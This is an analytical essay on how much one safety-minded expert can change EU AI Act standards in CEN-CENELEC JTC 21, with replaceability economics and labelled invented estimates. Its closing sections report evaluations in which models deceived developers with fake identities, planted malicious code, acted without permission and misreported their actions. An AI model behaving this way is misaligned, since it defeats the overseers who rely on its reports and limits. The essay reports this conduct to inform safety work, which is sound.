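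But good text can still be left out of the standard. Working Group 2 had set aside earlier contributions to finish the risk management standard sooner, even though the contributors had followed the usual advice to bring finished wording. It planned to use the contributions from 2026 in a separate catalogue of risks. The catalogue may be useful to companies, but its text would lack the legal effect of a cited standard unless the Commission cited the catalogue too.

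### A definition in ten days

Marečková's account is the most detailed public description of what one newcomer has done in JTC 21. She advises small and medium-sized firms on using AI. Six months before she wrote the account, she had never seen how a standards committee works from the inside. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that supports experts in standards work, gave her a fellowship that included money and a mentor.

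Ten days after she gained access to Working Group 4's documents, the group recorded her proposed definition in its official minutes as part of resolving open conditions on a draft. Seven weeks later she had seven formal comments on the same draft in the enquiry. Each began with an anonymised case from a real company and ended with replacement text. She combined them with another Czech expert's comments in one table, which the Czech standards body accepted unchanged.

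This is good evidence that a newcomer without a large company behind her can get words into the official record quickly. It also suggests that another non-profit expert's nine-month wait for documents was avoidable, although the newcomer's ten days are counted only from when she got access. By her account, the group discussed her definition on its merits despite her employer's size.

The account is much weaker evidence of how often newcomers succeed. StandICT.eu published it to encourage applications, and would have had less reason to publish one by a fellow whose proposals all failed. Suppose that twenty fellows each had a 5% chance of a quick success. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and her account could be the one that was published. Estimating a success rate would require knowing how many fellows tried, how many proposals they made and what happened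 to each one.

The account also covers only the first steps. A definition in the minutes can still change before publication, and the seven comments had reached the official record of the enquiry, which doesn't mean the group accepted them. The definition may also have been easy to agree on. A test that costs every provider money would probably have taken longer.

Marečková noticed that comments in the enquiry on logging, which closed in August, came overwhelmingly from a few large member states. A mirror committee in a small country may therefore welcome an additional expert's help. In a large country, she is more likely to find that someone has already entered her point in the comment table or that a colleague wants the opposite.

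### The measures of October 2025

With the AI Act standards well behind schedule, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted a package that changed when comments can affect a draft. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive those drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. The boards also allowed JTC 21 to publish a draft without a formal vote if the enquiry result was positive, in which case it would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

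In the invented example, a member of the small group can change "should" to "shall" while writing the sentence. An ordinary member of the working group sees the finished draft once before it goes out and has to persuade people who are trying to stop making changes. Someone who first reads the draft at the enquiry may send in a perfect comment and still see the draft pass and be published with "should".

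If the group would accept her comment 30% of the time, and JTC 21 skips the formal vote half the time, her chance of changing the first edition falls to 15%. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the chance that her comment persuades JTC 21 to hold the vote. Her comment stays on the list for the next edition, but by then companies will have organised their testing around the first.

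On 30 September the boards had also postponed the registration of new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request. Work on those projects could begin only after the responsible working group had resolved the enquiry comments on its requested standards. An expert who gave up on clause 7.3 and instead proposed a separate standard on testing whether systems evade oversight would therefore probably have had to wait.

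MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people already involved in the work opposed the package's move away from the usual consensus-based process. ETUC reported that experts in the working groups also raised concerns, and that the JTC 21 chair drew up an implementation plan with the convenors and project leaders to take account of them. Public descriptions don't give the plan's details, so it is hard to judge how much the experts obtained.

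CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the societal stakeholder organisations, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. This is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but an open enquiry is worth less to commenters who cannot affect the draft they are commenting on. The change was also not entirely temporary, since skipping the formal vote becomes normal from 2027. The later rule is better for commenters, though, because it allows technical changes after the enquiry.

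The effect on safety-minded people depends on when they joined. SaferAI staff attended the Copenhagen plenary in national delegations, and an organisation that already had active experts may have gained from working with fewer people. A newcomer in November 2025 would have faced a closed drafting group and a schedule for finishing the work without new participants.

JTC 21 expected its draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight to go to enquiry on 23 January 2026, but the schedule slipped. The enquiry Marečková mentions, apparently on that draft, closed only in August. If the committee had kept to its timetable, she would probably have arrived too late to comment.

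### EN 18286 from enquiry to citation

EN 18286, the quality management standard, is the only AI Act standard whose whole passage outsiders can follow, and then only in outline.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The committee approves the project |
| 14 October 2025 | Working Group 2 agrees on the draft |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Enquiry in the member countries |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
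| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

The first row leaves out the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which had already taken more than a year. Once the project existed, the group needed about twelve months to agree on a draft. People who were active during that year could shape the structure, the definitions and nearly every sentence, while enquiry commenters had twelve weeks to comment on the resulting draft.

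JTC 21 held a formal vote, although it had recently been given the freedom to skip it. The vote closed twenty weeks after the enquiry ended. Those weeks include the voting period, so the group probably had three or four months at most to resolve the comments and prepare the final text. CEN and CENELEC's announcements do not give the number of comments, the countries that sent them or the share that the group accepted.

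Outsiders can see one change, which is to the standard's scope. In the enquiry draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces in part, the scope covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. The final version, as StandICT.eu gives it, drops the word "improvement" and adds a sentence saying that the standard is mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service and is not specific to any sector.

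The new sentence seems to come more from an effort to align several documents than from one commenter who wanted to reassure providers of low-risk systems, although somebody must have proposed it first. JTC 21 had approved a very similar sentence for its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight in the autumn of 2025, and it had a task group looking for inconsistencies between its standards.

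The change to the scope matters a little to someone worried about general-purpose models. A provider of a general assistant could still adopt the standard, but the text now describes it as mainly for others. The loss of "improvement" may matter even less, because the enquiry draft had a whole clause on improvement, which the published text may have kept.

Consumer experts had a plausible chance to influence the text. On 3 October 2025, eleven days before the group agreed on its draft, ANEC presented a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights. A researcher would need the comment tables and successive drafts to find out whether the checklist changed any clause. The European Ombudsman has inspected documents that the Commission obtained from the standards organisations, so an investigator can see at least some of the paperwork.

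CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that Implementing Decision 2026/2274 then cited it. So a sentence that an expert got into the draft in September 2025 could have had legal effect thirteen months later, which is fast for standards work.

### What studies of other standards bodies found

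Researchers have better data on the internet and telecommunications standards of earlier decades. Their studies test whether effort, money and reputation affect which proposals succeed, but do not measure the effect of adding one person to a committee.

*Technological choice in voluntary standards committees* (Weiss and Sirbu, 1990) compared the coalitions behind rival technologies in a small number of contested decisions. The size of the firms in a coalition and how much they supported their position with written contributions both helped predict the winner. This is encouraging for an expert who is willing to write, but it suggests that she will need to write a good deal, or find a large ally, to beat a coalition of big companies. The study is observational, so firms may have written more in support of proposals they already expected to win.

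The clearest evidence on individuals comes from an accident at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. During a period of unusually many submissions, the emails announcing new proposals replaced some authors' names with "et al." *Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011) compared what happened to proposals when readers could and could not see a prominent name. It found that the names themselves could explain up to three-quarters of the difference in publication between high-status and low-status authors.

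This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of famous and unknown authors, because the volume of submissions, not the quality of the proposal, determined whether a name was hidden. It suggests busy people use reputation to choose what to read. The effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed a first screening and received closer scrutiny than usual.

Both results probably carry over to JTC 21 in part. An editor with 400 requests to answer has good reason to start with those from people he trusts. But the European process has its own screening, since enquiry comments are usually submitted in a country's name. Being unknown may therefore matter less for a newcomer whose comment has survived a mirror committee than for one who writes to the working group alone. That would also fit Marečková's experience, since the group discussed her definition in a meeting instead of skimming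 past it in an inbox.

Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied why the IETF took longer to set standards between 1993 and 2003. He compared documents meant to become standards with others that followed a similar process but set no standard. He linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain, which sharpened as the internet became commercial. An expert who asks for an expensive test should expect a similar conflict, and a group with a strict deadline may end it by keeping the existing wording.

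The IETF differs from JTC 21 in ways that limit the comparison. Anyone can join the IETF's mailing lists, its discussions are public, and countries do not vote. AI standards also deal with acceptable risk to other people, which engineers cannot settle by testing whether two machines can exchange data. The findings on attention and conflict still seem likely to hold for JTC 21, because they depend on participants being short of time and having money at stake, and both are common there. The size of the effects could be quite different.

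### Commenters, regular experts, editors and convenors

The main requirements in the enquiry draft of EN 18286 fill 29 pages. Suppose, as an invented example, that a standard of this length has about ten sentences per page and attracts 400 comments. The group debates 60 of them and settles the other 340 by adopting the editor's proposals.

| Role | Main opportunity | Main limit | Invented result |
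|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional commenter | Sends precise requests at the enquiry | Often absent when the group discusses them | 3 of 7 comments accepted, or about 1% of sentences |
| Regular expert | Drafts clauses and defends them for months | The group can rewrite her text | 1 page of 29 survives, or about 3% |
| Editor | Proposes answers to every comment | Has to carry out the group's decisions | A real choice of wording in 34 of the 340 undebated comments |
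| Convenor | Judges whether an objection still matters | Has to stay neutral | A close judgement on 20 of the 60 debated comments |

An occasional commenter can still make a difference if she chooses carefully which sentences to comment on. One accepted comment on the definition of severe failure could alter a dozen clauses, while several on punctuation would do nothing for safety. Her main weakness is that she isn't in the meetings, so if an engineer there proposes to weaken her wording, there may be nobody to explain why it was strict.

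A regular expert has that chance every time, and she learns which objections people will drop if she changes a word. She also hears about proposals before the group discusses them. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that if he were in a large company's place, he would solve the problem "before it comes to the table". A lone expert can do some of this by calling colleagues a week before the meeting, but an occasional commenter won't have the time.

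The editor probably has the most influence over ordinary wording. Most comments have one sensible answer, so the figure of 34 is based on the editor having a real choice in only a tenth of the comments that nobody debates. Even so, 34 is about eleven times the commenter's three successes. Of the seven international standards whose editors Corporate Europe Observatory could identify, Microsoft employees edited two and an IBM employee edited one, so companies evidently think the work is worth paying for. But an editor who slipped in changes the group had not agreed to would soon lose the group's trust, and possibly the job.

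A convenor matters most when the group is close to agreement and someone still objects. She can decide how long the group discusses a difficult comment and whether the opposition to it has faded. People outside the large companies can get the role. StandICT.eu lists one of its fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor for EN 18286, and Small Business Standards convenes the working group that wrote it. A safety advocate who becomes convenor is supposed to help the group agree, so she cannot argue for her own clause as freely as an ordinary member could.

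Both offices also require time on matters that have little to do with severe harm. An editor who took the job because of clause 7.3 would have to answer the other 399 comments as well.

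## Who would do the work otherwise, and an estimate of the difference

An editor who chooses the wording for 34 comments changes the standard only where another editor would have chosen differently. The same goes for a commenter with three accepted requests. Without her, another safety expert might have taken her place, or an official might have spotted the same weak clause. Either would reduce her counterfactual value. Writers on career choice have examined the first possibility in some detail.

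### The replaceability argument and its correction

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity doctor in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine. Sophie taking the job would then save one extra life a week.

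The philosopher MacAskill used the argument to favour earning money to give away. A donor can pay for a charity worker who would not otherwise have a job, whereas an applicant mostly changes who does the job. The figure of nine lives was only an illustration. He assumed that half the benefit of a typical graduate's charity job would happen anyway, and he noted that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in his example.

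80,000 Hours, the careers charity that had popularised the replaceability argument, later qualified it. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that the argument shows a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary. The best candidate may be far better than the runner-up, who is also free to do something useful elsewhere. The charity apologised for sometimes oversimplifying the argument, which it feared had discouraged people from taking jobs at effective organisations, including its own.

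Economics suggests a further correction. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* considers how many extra jobs of a certain type come into being when one more person offers to do that work. In a simple labour market, the newcomer pushes the wage down very slightly. Employers create a few more jobs in response, and a few other workers leave for different work. Let *D* measure how strongly employers' hiring responds to the wage, and *S* how strongly workers' willingness to take the job does. One newcomer then adds

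*D* / (*S* + *D*)

jobs, which is always between zero and one. If employers and workers respond equally, she adds half a job and displaces half a worker. The article suggests a figure between 0.5 and 1 for charities, because people who want charity work are slow to leave when pay falls. It puts the figure near one for highly specialised posts that employers struggle to fill, and near zero where a rule fixes the number of places, as in British medical training.

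In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn adds that some firms hire everyone who meets their standard, so a new employee there displaces nobody. In the comments below his essay, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs per newcomer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that firms that hire this way probably raise their standard as more people enter the field, so in the long run a newcomer again adds only a fraction of a job. These estimates are theoretical, and none concerns standards committees.

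### An open committee and a funded post

A national standards body can admit one more expert without removing another. *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) describes how WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, joined the standards work through the British standards body BSI in March 2026. By October it was proposing definitions and evaluation methods for watermarks in JTC 21's computer vision standards, and commenting on transparency and logging. It had also joined the British committee that follows the international work on JPEG and MPEG. Nothing in WITNESS's account suggests that anyone lost a place as a result.

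A volunteer who joins in this way is at the favourable end of the economists' range, since she adds a whole person to the committee. But she probably adds less than a whole person's work. Discussing her comments leaves the group less time for other people's, and a colleague who had meant to write about watermarks may now leave the subject to her. An open committee can also become less open, as JTC 21 did in October 2025 when it gave its most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active.

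A paid post is closer to Sophie's charity job. In 2026 SaferAI advertised for a *Standards Researcher* to work on texts for ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and NIST, with two to six trips a year. Suppose that if its first choice declined, there is a 70% chance that SaferAI would hire the runner-up, who would achieve 80% as much, and a 30% chance that it would leave the post empty. Then, on average, 56% of the work (0.7 × 0.8) would happen anyway, and hiring the first choice adds the other 44%. These figures are invented, but an applicant can improve on them by asking the employer, as 80,000 Hours advises, what it would do if it could not hire her.

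The 44% estimate doesn't account for what the runner-up does next. If he joins JTC 21 as a volunteer, the committee gains both of them. If he goes to a government institute, part of the effect of her taking the post occurs there rather than on the committee. A donor who pays for a post that would not otherwise exist has a stronger claim to counterfactual impact than either candidate, because without the money neither would do the work.

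### How many safety-minded experts are available

Few organisations are known to send experts to JTC 21 mainly to address severe risks. SaferAI does, and AI Standards Lab writes text for the committee. Other organisations send experts whose aims partly overlap with theirs. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, which ANEC set up in 2025 with money from the European AI & Society Fund. The Mercator Foundation funded an earlier project from 2022 to 2024. Experts who depend on grants may have to leave before a standard is finished.

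Perhaps five to twenty of JTC 21's 200 or more experts give priority to severe harm from AI. This guess rests on how few organisations specialise in it. If so, one more would raise their number by 5% to 20%. Nobody has counted them, and a company's engineer may hold the same priority without saying so.

Employers pay for this skill. Besides SaferAI's post, the same job board listed a second *Standards Researcher* job in 2026, at Security Level 5 in San Francisco, for $140,000 to $200,000 a year. The researcher would draft security standards to protect frontier AI infrastructure from attacks by states, and define the evidence an auditor would need. The advertisement mentions no seat on a formal committee. A job like this may draw a good drafter away from SC 42 or JTC 21, leaving the committees with fewer potential substitutes.

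Public money supports a larger group, though only a little of it goes to severe risks. *Following the Fellows* (Muscella, Marill et al., 2023) describes the first of nine calls in the current StandICT.eu programme, which drew 105 applications and funded 35 of them with €321,000, or about €9,200 each. At an assumed €50 an hour, that pays for roughly 180 hours of work per fellowship. Nine of the fellowships were on AI. Two of their titles refer to the AI Act or the Commission's request for standards, one is about solar power, and none mentions loss of control.

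Applications averaged 7.74 out of 10 for quality and successful ones averaged 8.9, so the 70 rejected ones must have averaged about 7.2. If a fellow had withdrawn, another decent applicant could probably have taken the money. But 70% of the fellows had held a StandICT fellowship before, which suggests that many already knew the committees and might have taken part without a new grant. Winning a fellowship therefore probably keeps another applicant from getting the money more often than it keeps them off the committee, since rejected applicants can still attend at their own expense.

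Membership fees vary between national bodies and are probably a smaller obstacle than time. ANEC tells civil society groups to budget for the workload, and warns that many will have to hire an outside expert because their own staff lack the technical knowledge. If a group pays for 400 hours over two years at €50 an hour, the work costs €20,000. A hypothetical membership fee of €1,000 a year would add €2,000, or a tenth.

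No study reports how long a newcomer usually takes to become effective, but the range is wide. One expert appeared in the minutes within ten days, while another waited nine months for documents. ANEC's task force held its first meeting and training in April 2025, six months before the enquiry on EN 18286 opened. Its members had time to prepare comments, but the working group had already been drafting for half a year by the time they began. A person who needs a year to learn the subject and the procedure has only one year of a two-year term left to apply them.

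The supply of safety-minded delegates may grow if the Commission's October 2026 proposal becomes law. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports that the proposal would strengthen the duty to include civil society and academics, and would create an EU centre of experts to advise on standardisation and coordinate the work with EU policy. If these measures bring in more safety-minded people, each will be easier to replace.

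How much an applicant adds depends on whether money or people are scarcer. If donors have funded two posts and ten good candidates apply, an eleventh adds almost nothing, but if both posts would otherwise stay empty for months, a qualified applicant adds nearly a whole worker. The StandICT figures point to a shortage of money, while Commission officials have complained of a shortage of technical expertise. Both could be true, because many willing applicants may be unable to write a testable requirement. Someone who can is probably hard to replace, even in a competitive post.

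### Corrections that somebody else would make

Even an expert with no substitute may add little if another safeguard would have led to the same correction. For example, the Commission could refuse to cite the standard until the group replaced "should" with "shall".

The European Commission says it has seven registered observers in JTC 21, five of whom work in the AI Office unit that oversees how the Act takes effect. The other two are less active. The observers attend plenaries, working groups and task groups, including a forum that looks for inconsistencies between the standards. The Commission says their presence helps to catch faults early, before they lead to rejection or another round of revision.

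In February 2025, officials, some from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed the drafts using the checklist that outside consultants apply to harmonised standards under other laws. The Commission has decided that its own staff will assess the finished AI Act standards with the same checklist. If a standard fails, the Commission will reconsider whether to write common specifications itself. It has completed this process once, for EN 18286, but the citation does not show which faults the officials found during the process.

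An official applying the checklist would probably find several problems in the invented clause. It doesn't define "severe failures", which leaves plenty of room for arbitrary choices, and it names no reproducible test. Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, so the official might ask the group to describe how the system must perform instead of what the provider must do.

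A clause can pass all these checks and still require very little. A test of 100 fixed questions is clear and reproducible, but it could miss most of the ways a system might cause severe harm. The officials do assess whether a standard gives the level of protection the Act requires. But if the Act does not clearly require a test of whether a system evades its operators' oversight, they have little basis for insisting on one.

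Several weak safeguards can add up to a strong one. Suppose that without the expert there is a 10% chance that another safety expert gets the clause corrected, a 10% chance that an engineer does, a 10% chance that somebody does so during the public enquiry, and a 30% chance that the Commission does. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7) = 49%.

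If the Commission has no legal ground to object, the figure falls to 27%. It would fall further if everyone overlooked the same danger, which is plausible when the Act does not name it. A safety-minded expert's work therefore overlaps most with the officials' work when she defends what the law already requires. She is harder to replace when she asks for a test that the law allows but does not require, although she is also less likely to get it.

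She may still save time. If officials rejected a finished standard over a fault she could have pointed out a year earlier, companies would have to wait while the group fixed it.

The confidential comment tables would show how often two participants ask for the same change, which would be good evidence of how replaceable each is.

### Three estimates

A simple formula combines the likely amount of work with both kinds of replaceability:

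changed clauses = *n* × (*p* − *q*) × *k*.

Here *n* is the number of substantive comments the expert makes, meaning those that would change what a company has to do. The chance that the group makes a given change is *p* if she takes part and *q* if she does not (*p*₁ and *p*₀ in the earlier examples). The last factor, *k*, is the chance that the change survives until publication. The table shows three cases over two years, all with invented inputs.

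| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive comments (*n*) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of the change with her (*p*) | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Chance without her (*q*) | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of surviving to publication (*k*) | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Changes the group makes with her there (*n* × *p*) | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| Clauses changed because of her | 0.25 | 2.1 | 14.4 |

The low case might describe a newcomer who joins a project late and works on a subject that others already cover. On average, four such people would change one clause between them. If her comments succeed or fail independently, she has about a 22% chance of changing anything. The middle case suits a regular expert with some support in the group. In the high case, an experienced drafter joins a project early, brings finished text on a subject nobody else knows, and meets little opposition.

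The high estimate is about 58 times the low one. The largest part of the gap comes from *p* − *q*, which rises eightfold, from 5 to 40 percentage points. The number of comments, *n*, rises fourfold, and the survival rate, *k*, rises by a factor of 1.8. The inputs rank in the same order when only one is changed from the middle case at a time. The result ranges from 0.7 to 5.6 clauses as *p* − *q* varies between its low and high values, from 1.05 to 4.2 as *n* does, and from 1.5 to 2.7 as *k* does.

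*p* − *q* is also the hardest input to measure. She can count her comments from her own records and check the published standard to see which changes survived, but *q* describes a process that never took place. Small errors in *q* matter when *p* and *q* are close. If the true value of *q* in the low case were 19% instead of 15%, she would change 0.05 clauses instead of 0.25.

Counting accepted comments avoids the difficulty by leaving *q* out. In the high case the count is 20, which overstates the 14.4 clauses she changes by about 40%. In the middle case it is 7, more than three times her effect, and in the low case it is eight times her effect. The method therefore overstates the effect most, proportionally, for the delegates who make the least difference. An organisation that rewarded its experts for accepted comments would also encourage them to request changes the group was about to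 make anyway.

The formula uses the same *k* whether or not she takes part, which may be too generous to her. Corrections that come late, for instance at the Commission's request, have fewer chances to disappear. If 90% of the changes that others would make in the middle case survived, compared with 70% of those made with her there, the estimate would be

20 × (0.35 × 0.7 − 0.20 × 0.9) = 1.3 clauses.

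The middle estimate of 2.1 clauses compares having the delegate with leaving her seat empty. If she is hired, the estimate must also account for the runner-up for the job. On the earlier assumptions about SaferAI's post, she makes only 44% of that difference, or about 0.9 clauses. A volunteer who displaces nobody can be credited with the full 2.1.

Someone who does not know which case applies could average them. With weights of 50% for the low case, 40% for the middle and 10% for the high, the average is 2.4 clauses, 60% of which comes from the high case. An organisation that sends many experts might reasonably accept that most will change very little if a few change a lot. For an individual deciding whether to spend two years on this work, the low case is the most likely result with these weights.

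There is too little public evidence to choose the weights with any confidence. The evidence shows that newcomers can get access and submit text, so ten or twenty comments over two years are realistic. It gives much less support for a 50% acceptance rate for contested safety clauses, or for a *q* as low as 10% in a process that the Commission monitors. The high case is probably rare in the requested AI Act standards, and more plausible in a new frontier-model project with few drafters.

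### Effects outside the formula

An expert's most useful contribution can be keeping a bad clause out of the standard. Suppose a colleague proposes letting providers skip the test whenever they judge the risk to be low, and she persuades him to withdraw the proposal. The published standard would not show that she did this. If two such proposals came up, and her presence raised the chance of stopping each from 30% to 50%, she would prevent 0.4 bad clauses on average. In the low case, that is more than the total number of clauses she changes through comments.

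Her presence can also delay the standard. If 20 comments each take 15 minutes of debate, the group spends five hours on them, or two and a half ordinary meetings. A dispute that requires a new draft takes far longer. Whether the delay does harm depends partly on how weak the text she is trying to improve is, and on whether companies need the standard before their legal duties begin.

People she trains may continue the work after she leaves. A mirror committee that learns from her how to write testable requirements could use that skill on several later standards. The same subtraction applies, since another colleague or a course like ANEC's might have taught it anyway. But the committees complain that they lack experienced drafters, so training someone who stays for ten years could matter more than any clause she writes herself.

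The formula's largest omission is probably that it counts every clause equally, regardless of its importance or how many of the relevant systems it reaches. Suppose that 18 of her 20 comments are minor, each worth 1 unit of safety if adopted, and the other two are major, each worth 50. Her presence raises the chance of a minor change by 15 percentage points and of a major one by only 3, because companies resist the major ones. With *k* at 70%, the minor comments yield 1.9 changed clauses and 1.9 units of value, while the major ones yield 0.04 clauses but 2.1 units. Someone who counted only changed clauses would see little reason to make the major comments, although they supply more than half of the value.

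### A second expert and a tenth

When the main task is to notice a gap, each additional expert adds less than the one before. If each expert has a one-in-five chance of noticing it, as assumed earlier, the tenth adds about 13% as much as the first. The real decline is probably steeper, because people who have read the same papers and worked for the same organisations tend to notice the same things.

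However, a tenth expert could work on a different draft. JTC 21 has five working groups, so some meetings are bound to clash. If the other nine experts all follow risk management, the cybersecurity standard may have no one whose main concern is severe harm. A tenth who worked on that standard could add nearly as much as a lone expert does elsewhere.

A second expert defending a clause can add more than the first. Suppose a contested test comes up at six meetings, and the group drops it unless a supporter is present every time. One expert who attends 80% of the meetings has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of attending all six. With two such experts, the chance that at least one is present is 96% for any given meeting and 78% for all six. The second expert adds 52 percentage points, twice as much as the first. A third adds only 17, because the first two already cover most of the meetings.

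A group can also work in several countries at once. ANEC's task force has members from countries including Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, who follow the work both nationally and at the European level. If each member persuaded their own mirror committee, the same request would appear in several national comment tables. One person working through one country cannot arrange that. Large companies already benefit from working in several countries. Members of a safety group could also divide the work, with one designing the test, another turning it into a requirement, and a third explaining to the other delegations what it would cost.

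The advantage shrinks if the group looks like a single lobby. A convenor who learns that six speakers from six countries share a funder may reasonably count them as one interest, and other members may tire of hearing the same point. The six would be harder to discount if each could explain why their own country needs the test they all support. An organisation with two reliable people on the risk management draft would probably gain more by sending a third to another working group, unless those two keep missing the same meetings.

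## What the same person could do at an AI safety institute, in a frontier laboratory or on legislation

A safety-minded expert whose colleagues already cover one draft could move to another working group or take a different job. To judge what she gives up by staying, she needs to ask the same questions about each alternative: what one person can change there, how soon, how binding the change is, who would do the work otherwise, and what can go wrong.

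Suppose the delegate is an evaluation engineer, who builds tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave, and that she has two years available. She wants developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it evades its operators' oversight. She could try to write that test into a standard, run it for a government or inside a company, or help legislators require it.

### Testing models for a government

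The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023, often before their release. It also develops ways to reduce the risks and works with companies and other governments to influence how AI develops. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before deployment. That figure comes from the annual report of the department that runs AISI, and it does not show how many of the vulnerabilities the developers would have found themselves.

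According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has recruited excellent technical staff despite paying less than private companies. The lower pay probably makes a good engineer harder to replace there, because the runner-up may accept a company's offer instead.

AISI is also growing. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million in October 2026. The American centre receives $10 million a year. If an employee costs £200,000 a year in Britain and $250,000 in the United States, including computing, these annual budgets would pay for about 330 and 40 people. These estimates rest on invented costs and are not staff counts, but one more engineer would be a much larger share of the American centre's staff.

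She would also be joining a less stable organisation. The government recently renamed the centre from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that one director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026 and that his successor resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

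AISI's main weakness is that it cannot compel companies to share their models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, which ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the British AI minister said in October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, so it is unclear how much access AISI had recovered.

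Access does not guarantee influence over a release either. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it. OpenAI had already slowed that model in August because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its internal evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI began the release on 3 September but restricted the strongest cyber features to a small group of trusted testers.

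On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had created fake identities to deceive developers and planted malicious code in open-source projects. It did this without authorisation and at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, but AISI's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning because it also attacked targets it had described as real. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cited the report as evidence that models already on the market carry risks. OpenAI may have learned of the results privately before the release, but the public accounts attribute the restrictions to OpenAI's own evaluations and do not show that AISI's work changed the terms.

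### How an institute's tests reach a standard

Testers at an institute can influence a standard without giving up their main job. Suppose the engineer runs her test on six models and records which results other testers can reproduce. She then rewrites the method as a clause, with a definition of "evading oversight", a procedure and a rule for reporting failures. She can take the clause to a working group herself or give it to an expert already in the group.

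The test would fit naturally into SC 42's project on benchmarking and red-teaming. Her text would come with evidence that the test works, which few comments have. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI's evaluation tools have already spread to safety non-profits in other countries. A committee may accept a method more readily if several organisations already use it.

The Indian Express reports that early access to models also lets AISI contribute to emerging international safety standards, but it gives no example of a clause that came from AISI. The American centre's draft benchmarking practices are a more visible contribution. Outsiders can also supply material, as the private company Scale AI did when it published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

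A published standard should not contain the exact questions in a safety test, because developers could train their models to pass it. The standard could describe how to construct the test and measure the result, while an institute keeps the questions private. The engineer would then be useful at both the standards body and the institute, since someone has to make sure the public method and the private test still measure the same thing.

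### Testing models inside a laboratory

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to complete complex tasks with little human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done.

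Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported its actions. It had also become less "lazy", or less likely to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the model's persistence against the risk that it would exceed its instructions.

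The company's researchers flagged the behaviour during testing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Mint credits the safety team. This is good evidence that people in jobs like the engineer's supplied the reason for the decision. But the public accounts do not report who made the final choice, whether anyone opposed it, or whether one test mattered more than the rest.

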